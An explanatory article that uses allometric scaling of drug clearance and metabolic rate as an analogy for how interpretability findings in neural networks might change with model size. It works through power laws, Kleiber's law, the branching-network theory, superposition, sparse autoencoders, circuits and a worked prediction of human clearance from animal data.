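# Allometric scaling in pharmacology as a model for how network mechanisms change with model size

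## Power laws, drug clearance and the parts of a neural network

Allometric scaling predicts how a property of an animal changes with its body size. Pharmacologists use it mainly to choose a dose for the first human trial of a new drug, when the available measurements come mostly from mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. They plot a quantity such as the speed of elimination against body weight for those species, draw a line through the points, and extend the line to a person of 70 kg. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method, treats the result as a "disciplined starting hypothesis" that needs checking against other evidence.

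The animal data exist largely because regulators ask for them. International guidelines for conventional drugs require safety results from a rodent and a non-rodent, such as a dog, minipig or monkey, according to the *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies* by NC3Rs, a British body that works to reduce animal experiments. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), clarified in September that developers may use non-animal methods, such as human cells or computer models, where appropriate, though animal studies remain allowed.

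Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's internal numbers, what procedure the network carries out. Like pharmacologists, researchers in this field need to know whether findings from small systems hold in larger ones. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, notes that most of the detailed studies deal with small or mid-sized models and narrow tasks. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) asks whether such work stays feasible once models have billions of parameters, and *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) treats generalization across model sizes as a central question for the field. By contrast, *Position* (2025) claims that small-model findings "reliably generalize", and argues that leading laboratories should have to release small "analog" versions of their models.

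Both groups measure small systems to learn about large ones. Pharmacologists have a formula for extrapolating from one to the other, but experiments must determine whether quantities inside networks follow a similar formula. The comparison is only an analogy, since a network has no liver or blood supply and need not behave like a mammal.

### The power law

An allometric law is a power law in body size. It has the form

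Y = aW^b

where Y is the quantity of interest, W is body weight, a is the coefficient and b is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log Y = log a + b log W

and this is the equation of a straight line. If one plots log Y against log W, the slope of the line is b, and its height at W = 1 is log a. On logarithmic axes each equal step multiplies instead of adding, so a 20-gram mouse and a 70 kg human fit comfortably on one page, and ordinary linear regression is enough to find a and b.

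An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a rat of 0.25 kg clears a drug at 10 mL per minute and a dog of 25 kg clears it at 316 mL per minute. Weight has risen 100-fold and clearance 31.6-fold. The slope is log 31.6 divided by log 100, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Working back from the rat, the coefficient comes to about 28 mL per minute, which is the clearance the line assigns to an animal of exactly 1 kg. (Two points always lie on some straight line, of course, so these two animals cannot test whether the law holds. That takes a third.)

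Most of the interest lies in the exponent. The coefficient changes if one weighs the animals in grams instead of kilograms; the exponent does not, and it alone fixes what happens when size is multiplied by a given factor. For a 100-fold increase in size:

| Exponent b | Y grows by a factor of | Y per unit of size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | stays the same |
| 0.75 | about 32 | falls to about a third |
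| 0.5 | 10 | falls to a tenth |

With an exponent of 1, Y is proportional to size. With an exponent between 0 and 1, Y grows sublinearly, so a larger animal has more of Y in total but less of it per kilogram. With an exponent above 1, Y grows faster than size, and with a negative exponent, Y decreases as size increases.

### Clearance, volume of distribution and half-life

Pharmacologists most want to scale clearance, the volume of plasma (the liquid part of blood) that the body frees of a drug per unit of time. Total clearance is the sum of the clearances of the different organs. In an example from StatPearls, a medical reference work, the kidneys clear 20 mL of plasma per minute and the liver 5 mL, for a total of 25 mL per minute.

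Clearance is a volume per minute, not an amount of drug per minute. Multiplying it by the drug's concentration gives the amount removed per minute. If plasma holds 2 mg of the drug per litre, a clearance of 25 mL per minute removes 0.05 mg each minute. When the concentration has dropped to 1 mg per litre, the same clearance removes half as much. For most drugs, clearance stays constant and the amount removed is proportional to the concentration, which is called first-order elimination. This no longer holds when the enzymes or transporters that remove the drug reach capacity.

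Volume of distribution relates the total amount of drug in the body to the concentration in plasma:

volume of distribution = amount in the body / plasma concentration

If the body holds 100 mg of a drug and the plasma concentration is 2 mg per litre, the volume of distribution is 50 litres. An adult has only about 3 litres of plasma, so the 50 litres do not correspond to any one fluid. The University of Lausanne's *Volume of Distribution* describes this as an apparent volume, not a physical space. A drug that moves out of the blood and accumulates in fat leaves little in the plasma, so dividing the amount in the body by the plasma concentration gives a very large volume.

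Half-life is the time the body takes to halve the amount of drug it contains, and it follows from the other two quantities. Each minute the body removes an amount equal to clearance times concentration. Since concentration is amount divided by volume, the body removes a constant fraction, clearance / volume, of whatever is left. Anything that shrinks by a constant fraction decays exponentially, and the time it takes to halve is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by that fraction. Hence the formula in StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*:

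half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution / clearance

A drug with a volume of 50 litres and a clearance of 25 mL per minute (1.5 litres per hour) has a half-life of about 23 hours. After 3.3 half-lives, or a little over three days, 90% of the drug is gone.

Because half-life is a ratio, it can mislead on its own. Teaching material from the University of Aberdeen notes that warfarin and nortriptyline have similar half-lives, although warfarin's volume and clearance are both low and nortriptyline's are both high. Gentamicin and chloroquine have similar clearances, yet their half-lives differ 1,000-fold because chloroquine's volume of distribution is much larger. *Linking biomimetic binding measurements to pharmacokinetic models of volume of distribution* describes how volume mainly sets the loading dose, the initial amount that brings plasma up to a target concentration, while clearance sets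 the maintenance dose that keeps it there. For these reasons, pharmacologists tend to scale clearance and volume separately and then calculate the half-life from them.

Mallillin and colleagues give an exponent close to 0.75 for clearance, matching Kleiber's law for the rate at which animals use energy, and one near 1 for volume. Half-life is proportional to volume divided by clearance, and dividing one power law by another subtracts the exponents, so half-life should scale with an exponent of about 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. An animal 100 times heavier would keep the drug roughly three times as long.

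All of this belongs to pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolizes and excretes a drug. Pharmacodynamics is the study of what the drug does to the body, usually by binding to a receptor and either triggering or blocking the response that the receptor controls. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, a primer for eye doctors, makes the same distinction. It matters for scaling because two species can respond quite differently to the same concentration of a drug, so a correct forecast of the concentration in human blood is not enough to predict the drug's effect.

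### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights that set how strongly one unit influences another. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's output for a particular input is its activation. A model's size usually means its parameter count. A model family is a set of models of different sizes built to one design. The Pythia family, for example, ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

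The networks discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads this list and adds to its values. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

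Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. A neuron that responds to a single coherent property is monosemantic. Because so many neurons are polysemantic, interpretability researchers have shifted much of their attention from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modeled as a direction. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons form a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the more strongly a feature is present, the further the point moves along that feature's direction. In older word models, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction encoded gender.

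The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts any property that humans find understandable, but a network may well rely on properties that nobody understands yet. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and they did not insist on it. This definition also refers to network size, which is awkward for anyone interested in scaling.

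A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to store five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

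This arrangement makes the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if each arrow has length 1, a fully present feature produces a false reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbours. The false reading on the two far corners is −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. These errors do little harm as long as the features are sparse, that is, rarely present, because two features then seldom occur together and distort each other's readings.

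### Sparse autoencoders

If a model packs its features into superposition, reading off single neurons will not recover them. The standard tool for the job is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It holds a dictionary of directions, usually far more of them than the layer has dimensions, and it rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries:

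x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂, … are the dictionary's directions, f₁, f₂, … are their strengths on this input (never negative, mostly zero), and b is a fixed offset. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. A heavier penalty leaves fewer directions active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other landmarks. It also activated on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article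 in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers set the entry's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is better evidence than the matching texts because it shows that the entry affects the model's output as well as tracking its input.

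Templeton and colleagues call every dictionary entry a feature. Many researchers now call the entry a latent and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. The distinction is useful because the number of latents in a dictionary is not the number of features in the model. Researchers choose the number of latents before training starts, and many latents may go unused. In the 34-million-entry dictionary, about 65% did not activate on a sample of ten million tokens.

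### Circuits

Features describe what a network represents, while a circuit describes how it gets from input to answer on one task. The model can be drawn as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task by itself.

The best-known example concerns indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 sentences of this type it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit they found carries out a procedure that a person could follow:

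1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Separate groups of heads handle the steps. "Duplicate token heads" detect that John has already appeared. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) steer later heads away from the repeated name. "Name mover heads" then copy the remaining name to the output. With some supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position, so the circuit's relative size depends a good deal on which of the two is counted.

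To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the remainder matches the full model. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside component's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar intact. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) fed the outside connections activations from a sentence in which Mary does the giving, and checked whether the circuit still answered "Mary" for the original sentence. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. A stricter threshold would generally have given a bigger circuit.

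GPT-2 small contains "backup name mover heads", which normally do little but take over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. Whether they belong to the circuit depends on whether it is defined as only the parts normally in use or as every part that could take over.

### Neural scaling laws

One power law is already routine in machine learning. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. A neural scaling law is a fitted relation between the loss and the model's size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. For size it typically looks like this:

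L = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is a floor that no increase in size removes, and A and α are positive constants. The part above the floor is a power law with exponent −α. Suppose that E is 2, that the present loss is 3 and that α is 0.5. A model 100 times larger would cut the excess from 1 to 0.1, for a loss of 2.1. On logarithmic axes the excess falls along a straight line, while the raw loss bends and flattens out as it nears the floor.

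Engineers use such fits to plan large training runs from small ones. Templeton and colleagues found that their autoencoders' loss and best learning rate both fell roughly as power laws in computation, and they extrapolated the learning-rate trend to choose settings for larger runs. *Position* cites the smooth growth of capabilities with size as a reason to expect that safety findings from small models will hold in large ones. That inference needs an extra premise, because the loss is a single score for a model's predictions and does not determine how many features the model represents or how many components its circuits contain.

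## Why metabolic rate and clearance rise more slowly than body weight

The exponent of about 0.75 that pharmacologists expect for clearance comes from measurements of the energy animals use at rest. Basal metabolic rate is the heat an adult animal gives off per unit of time while it is fasting, motionless and at a temperature where it spends no extra energy on warming or cooling itself. Researchers usually calculate it from oxygen consumption, because burning any food releases about 450 kJ per mole of oxygen. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, trace the first measurement to 1783, when Lavoisier and Laplace shut a guinea pig in a vessel packed with ice and measured how much ice melted.

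A cow uses more energy than a rabbit but less per kilogram. Biologists have argued for almost two centuries about how much less and why.

### Heat loss and the exponent 2/3

The older explanation starts from the skin. Sarrus and Rameaux proposed it in the late 1830s, and Max Rubner checked it in dogs in 1883, as *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* recounts. Biologists often call it Rubner's surface law. The reasoning has four steps:

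1. A warm-blooded animal keeps a steady temperature, so it must produce heat as fast as it loses heat.
2. Heat leaves through the surface, so the rate of loss is proportional to surface area.
3. Among bodies of the same shape, area grows as the square of length and volume as the cube, so area grows as volume to the power 2/3.
4. Animals have about the same density, so volume is proportional to weight.

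If heat production is proportional to skin area, metabolic rate should grow as W^(2/3), where W is body weight. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much but has only four times the skin area, so each kilogram would produce half as much heat.

The second step needs more than it seems to. Heat loss also depends on insulation and on the temperature difference between skin and air:

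B = h × A × (skin temperature − air temperature)

Here B is metabolic rate, A is surface area and h measures how easily heat escapes. The 2/3 exponent follows only if h and the temperature difference are the same in every species, and Ilker and colleagues report that they are not. Fur insulates better in larger mammals, up to about 10 kg, which lowers h. Larger mammals can also rest in colder air without raising their metabolism (a polar bear can do so at −30 °C), and the temperature difference they tolerate grows roughly as W^0.2. If h fell as W^−0.12, the exponent for metabolic rate would be 2/3 + 0.2 − 0.12, or about 0.75, because exponents add when quantities are multiplied. The surface argument therefore does not single out 2/3. It also does not cover fish and reptiles, which do not keep warm by producing heat, yet metabolic rate in cold-blooded animals also rises more slowly than weight,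 with an exponent of about 0.8.

### Kleiber's law

Max Kleiber, who studied farm animals, challenged the surface law in 1932 with 13 measurements of animals ranging from a dove to a steer. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74. In the same year, Brody and Procter fitted data from more than 50 species and got 0.734 for mammals and 0.64 for birds. Modern surveys with far more animals give nearly the same values, 0.73 for mammals and 0.66 for birds.

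Kleiber later settled on 3/4 as a general exponent. He saw little point in arguing over the difference between 0.734 and 0.75, and 3/4 was easier to work out on a slide rule. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* also says that the exponent theorists later tried to derive began as a convenient rounding of a regression slope.

### The branching network and the exponent 3/4

In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed that the circulation of the blood explains the 3/4. Their model treats the blood vessels as a tree of tubes, from the aorta down to the capillaries. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, count eight assumptions behind it. Some mainly simplify the sums, such as the assumption that all vessels at the same level of the tree are identical. The exponent comes from these premises:

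1. The supply network governs how metabolic rate depends on weight. This lets the geometry of the vessels fix the exponent.
2. Capillaries have the same size and the same flow in every species. Metabolic rate is then proportional to the number of capillaries.
3. The network fills the body, so that it can feed every cell. When a vessel splits in two, each branch serves half as much tissue. Volume goes as the cube of length, so the parent is longer than its branches by the cube root of 2, about 1.26.
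4. Natural selection has minimized the energy lost in pumping. In large arteries, where blood moves in pulses, energy is lost when pressure waves reflect at branch points. The reflections vanish if the two branches together have the same cross-sectional area as the parent.
5. Blood volume is proportional to body weight. West, Brown and Enquist derived this from the energy premise, and measurements in mammals support it.

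Each level of large vessels has the same total cross-sectional area as the next level farther from the heart, but its vessels are 1.26 times longer. It therefore holds 26% more blood, and the largest vessels hold most of the total.

If one animal has 8 times as many capillaries as another, its blood vessels go through three more rounds of splitting, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Its aorta has 8 times the cross-section and is 1.26³ ≈ 2 times as long, so it holds 16 times as much blood. Weight is proportional to blood volume, so the animal weighs 16 times as much. Metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, so it is only 8 times as high, which is 16^(3/4).

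Blood volume grows as the number of capillaries to the power 4/3. This exponent is the sum of 1, from the constant cross-section, and 1/3, from filling three-dimensional space. The number of capillaries therefore grows as blood volume to the power 3/4. *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (2021) notes that the exponent depends only on the constants of the branching network.

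Small vessels follow a different rule because friction causes most of their energy loss. The design that loses the least energy increases the total cross-section by a factor of 1.26 at each split. This exactly offsets the shortening of the vessels, so every level holds the same amount of blood. If the whole network were like that, weight would grow almost in proportion to the number of capillaries, and the exponent would be close to 1. The 3/4 exponent therefore depends on the large arteries holding most of the blood.

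### Trouble with the premises

The large arteries dominate completely only in an infinitely large animal. With both kinds of vessel in the sum, the model gives

W = c₁B^(4/3) + c₂B

where the first term comes from the large arteries and the second from the small vessels. The second term matters more in small animals, so on logarithmic axes the line should be steepest for the smallest mammals and flatten towards 3/4 as they get bigger. Savage and colleagues fitted a straight line to the model's own output over the range of sizes that mammals cover and got 0.81, which is higher than the measured exponent. Real data also bend the opposite way, with a shallower slope for small mammals and a steeper one for large.

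Savage and colleagues still defended the general approach. The calculation showed that the model could produce exponents other than 3/4, which critics had denied. But its predictions did not fit the data, so either the model needed amending or the data needed re-examining.

West, Brown and Enquist also applied their theory to plants, but its premise about filling space is poorly supported there. According to *Flow similarity, stochastic branching, and quarter power scaling in plants* (2015), several studies found that branching preserves cross-sectional area, as the theory requires, but that branch lengths largely don't match the theory. The paper proposes another way to derive the 3/4 exponent, using networks that conserve the fluid's flow rate and speed.

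*The Scaling of Maximum and Basal Metabolic Rates of Mammals and Birds* reports that an animal's maximum metabolic rate, reached during exercise, scales with body weight with an exponent of about 0.86. The same vessels supply the animal at rest and at full exertion, so vessel geometry alone cannot easily explain why the two rates have different exponents. The paper reworks the network model to produce both.

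### What the animal data show

In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz took an exponent of 2/3 as the default and found little reason in the standard data sets to reject it for birds or small mammals.

| Animals | Species | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals under 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 |
| All mammals | 391 | 0.710 |
| Birds | 398 | 0.666 |
| Kleiber's animals under 10 kg | 5 | 0.667 |
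| Kleiber's animals over 10 kg | 8 | 0.754 |

Only 34 of the 391 mammals weigh more than 10 kg, so the steeper slope among the heaviest mammals may be real or may reflect a shortage of data. Dodds and colleagues found weaknesses in two classic sources for the 3/4 law, though they did not propose a 2/3 law in its place. In Brody's 1945 list of 67 mammals, 32 entries were not raw measurements, and most of those came from earlier empirical formulas. Biologists often cite Hemmingsen for the universality of 3/4, but he chose the slope of his line for mammals, 0.73, before drawing it.

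Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, also found a slope that rises with weight, in collections of 391 and 619 species. He explained it by the different ways in which tissues scale: muscle grows roughly in proportion to the body, while the brain and the linings of the skin and gut do not. A sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* uses the simplest such sum:

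B = c₁W + c₂W^(2/3)

On logarithmic axes, the curve's slope is an average of 1 and 2/3, weighted by each term's share of the total. Where the term with exponent 1 supplies a quarter of the total, the slope is exactly 3/4. The curve also bends in the same direction as the data. In this model, B is the animal's energy intake, which is divided between useful work and waste heat. Ilker and colleagues object to this interpretation because experiments measure only the heat.

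The exponent also depends on which species are grouped together. In one set of birds it was 0.668 overall, but 0.724 for perching birds and 0.723 for the rest. Perching birds tend to be smaller and to use more energy for their weight, so a single line fitted to all the birds is flatter than the line for either group. Combining groups can also raise the exponent. From bacteria to whales, over 22 orders of magnitude in mass, metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass, even though mammals, birds and cold-blooded animals each have an exponent below 1.

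Correcting for temperature can also change the estimated exponent. White and Seymour adjusted mammals to a common body temperature, averaged over whole orders of species, and found an exponent close to 2/3. Savage and others then argued for 3/4, and three later papers rejected both.

### A derivation from 2026

Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, turns the question round and asks what exponent follows from any given branching rule. Suppose a vessel of radius r₀ splits into branches of radius r₁ and r₂ so that

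r₀^q = r₁^q + r₂^q

With q = 2 the split preserves cross-sectional area, and with q = 3 it follows the friction-minimizing rule. In a space of d dimensions, the exponent for metabolic rate is then

b = dq / (2d + q)

For d = 3, this gives an exponent of 3/4 when q is 2 and 1 when q is 3. At exactly q = 3, the relation is not a pure power law, because every level of the tree holds the same volume. The formula still requires capillaries of fixed size and blood volume proportional to weight.

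The argument for a 3/4 exponent also needs a reason for q to be 2. Marchesi argues that wave reflections vanish at that value, but they do so only if pressure waves travel at the same speed in wide and narrow vessels. For elastic arteries in which wave speed depends on radius, the paper's own calculation gives q = 5/2 and an exponent of about 0.88. The 3/4 exponent therefore holds only to the extent that wave speed is nearly constant across the largest arteries.

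Marchesi presents the result as a correction of West, Brown and Enquist, claiming that they assumed q = 3. But their model, as Savage and colleagues describe it, uses q = 2 in the large arteries and q = 3 only in the small vessels, so the two derivations are closer than Marchesi suggests.

Some of the predictions already look doubtful. For networks that meet its conditions, the theory allows exponents between 3/4 and 1, but the exponents for birds and small mammals are near 0.67. Marchesi estimates that departures from proportional blood volume could change the exponent by about 0.05, which would only lower it from 3/4 to 0.70. The theory also predicts an exponent near 2/3 for free-living flatworms, which have no circulatory system, but Ilker and colleagues describe measurements of one such flatworm, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, that give an exponent very close to 3/4. Finally, the theory predicts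 that the exponent rises to about 0.9 in very small mammals, and its formula gives a transition at roughly 9 g. Dodds and colleagues had only 17 species under 10 g, too few to estimate the slope reliably.

### From metabolic rate to clearance

Drug clearance has nothing directly to do with heat. The link runs through the organs. An organ clears a drug from the blood that flows through it, and the simplest standard model of the liver is

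clearance = Q × fC / (Q + fC)

Q is blood flow, f is the fraction of the drug not bound to proteins, and C is the intrinsic clearance, meaning the clearance the enzymes could achieve if blood flow set no limit. When the enzymes are fast, the liver removes nearly all the drug that reaches it, so clearance is close to Q. When they are slow, clearance is close to fC and hardly depends on blood flow.

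The clearance of a drug that is metabolized quickly scales with the same exponent as liver blood flow, while the clearance of a drug that is metabolized slowly scales with the same exponent as enzyme capacity, which depends on the size of the liver and the amount of enzyme per gram. Mallillin and colleagues attribute an exponent near 0.75 to the fact that blood flow and metabolic capacity both rise more slowly than body weight. Blood flow is plausibly connected to Kleiber's law, since blood carries the oxygen that tissues use.

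Kleiber's law does not fully explain how clearance scales, because it describes the whole body and organs differ. Ilker and colleagues combined measurements of organ mass with measurements of energy use per gram and obtained exponents of 0.63 to 0.69 for the liver and 0.73 to 0.77 for the kidney. The data are noisy, partly because many come from slices of tissue kept alive in solution. If these exponents are right, and if clearance followed each organ's energy use, clearance would scale with an exponent closer to 2/3 for drugs cleared by the liver and closer to 3/4 for drugs cleared by the kidney. The assumption that clearance follows energy use is generous, because an enzyme that breaks down a particular drug need not be present in proportion to the oxygen a liver consumes, and f can vary from species to species.

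Pharmacologists disagree about how widely the theory applies. In a 2016 exchange on PharmPK, an online forum, Kathryn, a modeller, asked whether the exponent of 3/4 still applied to drugs that the gut absorbs poorly. Nick Holford of the University of Auckland replied that theory predicts 3/4 for many bodily functions, but conceded that it does not clearly distinguish intrinsic clearance from clearance limited by blood flow. Steven Shafer of Stanford knew of no theory that justified 3/4 within a single species, and wanted data showing that it worked better than simple proportionality. Holford answered that the theory is based only on mass, not species. He cited a large study of busulfan in patients from infants to adults that found no evidence against 3/4.

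This dispute persists partly because weight ranges are narrow. Between adults of 50 kg and 100 kg, exponents of 3/4 and 1 give predictions that differ by only 19%, which ordinary variation between patients can hide. Another participant cited exponent estimates for 56 drugs that averaged 0.65 but ranged from about 0.1 to 1.2.

Across species the choice matters more. The invented rat from the previous section weighs 0.25 kg and clears 10 mL per minute. A 70 kg human weighs 280 times as much:

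| Exponent | Multiply the rat's clearance by | Predicted human clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 43 | 430 mL per minute |
| 3/4 | 68 | 680 mL per minute |
| 0.81 | 96 | 960 mL per minute |
| 1 | 280 | 2,800 mL per minute |

The two classic exponents, 2/3 and 3/4, give predictions that differ by a factor of 1.6. Scaling in proportion to weight gives about four times the 3/4 prediction, so ignoring the sublinear growth is a much worse mistake than choosing the wrong one of the two exponents. The difference between their predictions also depends on the starting animal. It is nearly twofold from a 20 g mouse but only 18% from a 10 kg dog.

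### Derived and fitted exponents

Kleiber's exponent of 0.74 was the slope of a line fitted through 13 points, whereas West, Brown and Enquist derived theirs, 3/4, from premises about vessels. A fitted exponent describes the animals in the sample and can be very useful among similar animals, but by itself it gives no reason to expect the line to continue beyond them. If the premises behind a derived exponent are true, they give such a reason and also indicate where the line should bend or break.

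Quite different mechanisms lead to an exponent of 3/4, so measuring that exponent doesn't confirm any one of them. Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo derived it with hardly any assumptions about anatomy. If the places that need blood are spread evenly through a body of length L, their number grows as L³ and their average distance from the heart as L. The blood in transit then grows as L⁴, and if weight is proportional to blood volume, metabolic rate grows as W^(3/4). In 1973, McMahon derived the same exponent from the thickness columns need to avoid buckling under their own weight, assuming that metabolic rate follows muscle power. Better tests use predictions on which the mechanisms differ, such as the direction in which the line bends, or check the premises directly, as researchers did with the branch lengths of plants.

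West, Brown and Enquist used 3/4 scaling to predict how animals grow, and the growth records of species as different as cows and guppies fell onto a single curve after rescaling. Ilker and colleagues got the same result with exponents of 0.55 and 0.95. The fit therefore supports sublinear scaling in general but gives almost no evidence that the exponent is 3/4.

The flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which grows when it eats and shrinks when it starves, is a rare case in which researchers know why metabolic rate rises more slowly than body weight (W). Larger worms have heavier cells because they store more fat and glycogen, but energy use per cell barely changes. Mass per cell grows as about W^(1/4), so the number of cells, and with it the metabolic rate, grows as about W^(3/4). Knowing this, researchers can predict that a flatworm that grew without storing fuel should have an exponent closer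 to 1, which they could not predict from a fitted slope alone.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (Altmann, 2024) concludes that long-running disputes over laws of this kind come much more from differences in statistical methods, models and interpretation than from new observations. Interpretation matters for clearance when animal data are used to predict human values. A pharmacologist who estimates a drug's exponent from a rat, a monkey and a dog must extrapolate to humans, who usually weigh more than any of the three. Kleiber's law makes a sublinear exponent plausible, but the extrapolation also requires that humans handle the drug as the animals do.

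## Predicting human clearance and a first dose from animals

In simple allometry, pharmacologists extend the line fitted to the animals' clearances and read off the human value without correcting for anything else. The method is quick and the arithmetic is easy to check, but the prediction is based on only three or four data points.

### A worked example

Mallillin and colleagues demonstrate the method with a hypothetical drug and four species. The second and third columns of this table hold their data, and the rest comes from running the regression on those data.

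| Species | Weight (kg) | Clearance (mL/min) | Clearance on the fitted line | Exponent without this species | Human prediction without this species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 70 |
| Rat | 0.25 | 6.25 | 3.7 | 0.64 | 108 |
| Monkey | 5 | 15 | 22 | 0.66 | 169 |
| Dog | 10 | 40 | 34 | 0.56 | 85 |

Taking logarithms of weight and clearance and fitting a straight line by least squares gives

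log₁₀(clearance) = 0.603 × log₁₀(weight) + 0.931

The exponent is 0.603. The logarithm of 70 is 1.845, so the logarithm of human clearance is 0.603 × 1.845 + 0.931 = 2.043, and the predicted clearance is about 110 mL/min.

The data from the four animals are compatible with a human clearance anywhere in a 300-fold range. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the clearance of a new species of human weight 95 times in 100, runs from roughly 6 to 1,970 mL/min. It is this wide even though the line fits the data closely, with an R² (the share of the variation in log clearance that the line accounts for) of 0.94.

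Both numbers can be correct because R² measures the line's errors relative to the total spread of the data. Clearance rises 57-fold from the mouse to the dog, so an error of 50% or 70% is small by comparison. In this example, the rat's clearance is 1.7 times the fitted value, and the monkey's is only two thirds of it. Real data show the same pattern. *Multi-species assessment of propranolol pharmacokinetics via minimal and whole-body PBPK modeling* reports an R² of 0.95 across seven species for propranolol, a heart drug, although the rabbit's clearance was 2.7 times the fitted value. For the diabetes drug metformin, *Meta-Assessment of Metformin Absorption and Disposition Pharmacokinetics in Nine Species* reports an R² of 0.85, although the rabbit and the cat were off the line by factors of 6.3 and 4.5. A prediction for humans could be off by as much as those for the rabbits, even when R²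 is high.

The width of the prediction interval depends on

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

where s is the typical scatter of the animals around the line, n is the number of species, x is the logarithm of human weight, x̄ is the average logarithm of the animals' weights, and S is the sum of the animals' squared distances from that average. The 1 stands for the new species' own scatter. The term 1/n, a quarter here, reflects doubt about the height of the line. The last term reflects doubt about its slope, which does more damage the further one moves from the middle of the data. It is 0.29 for the dog and 0.89 for the human.

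Statisticians then multiply the result by a number that depends on how precisely they can estimate the scatter from the data. This number is about 2 with many species, but it rises to 4.3 with four, which is only two more than the minimum needed to fit a line. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the scatter. If pharmacologists knew the scatter exactly, the interval would shrink to about 25 to 490 mL/min. With the full multiplier, the formula gives about 4 to 2,900 mL/min for these four animals, so the published interval is, if anything, too narrow.

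Even the wider interval assumes that humans follow the same line as the animals.

### Leaving out one species

Dropping each species in turn and repeating the fit shows how much the prediction depends on any one animal. In the example, the predicted human clearance then ranges from 70 to 169 mL/min. Dropping the rat barely changes the prediction, because its weight is near the middle of the range and the other three animals already determine the line there. Without the mouse, the exponent drops from 0.60 to 0.44. Without the monkey, whose clearance is low for its weight, the prediction rises by half. This check understates the total uncertainty because the four fits share most of their data.

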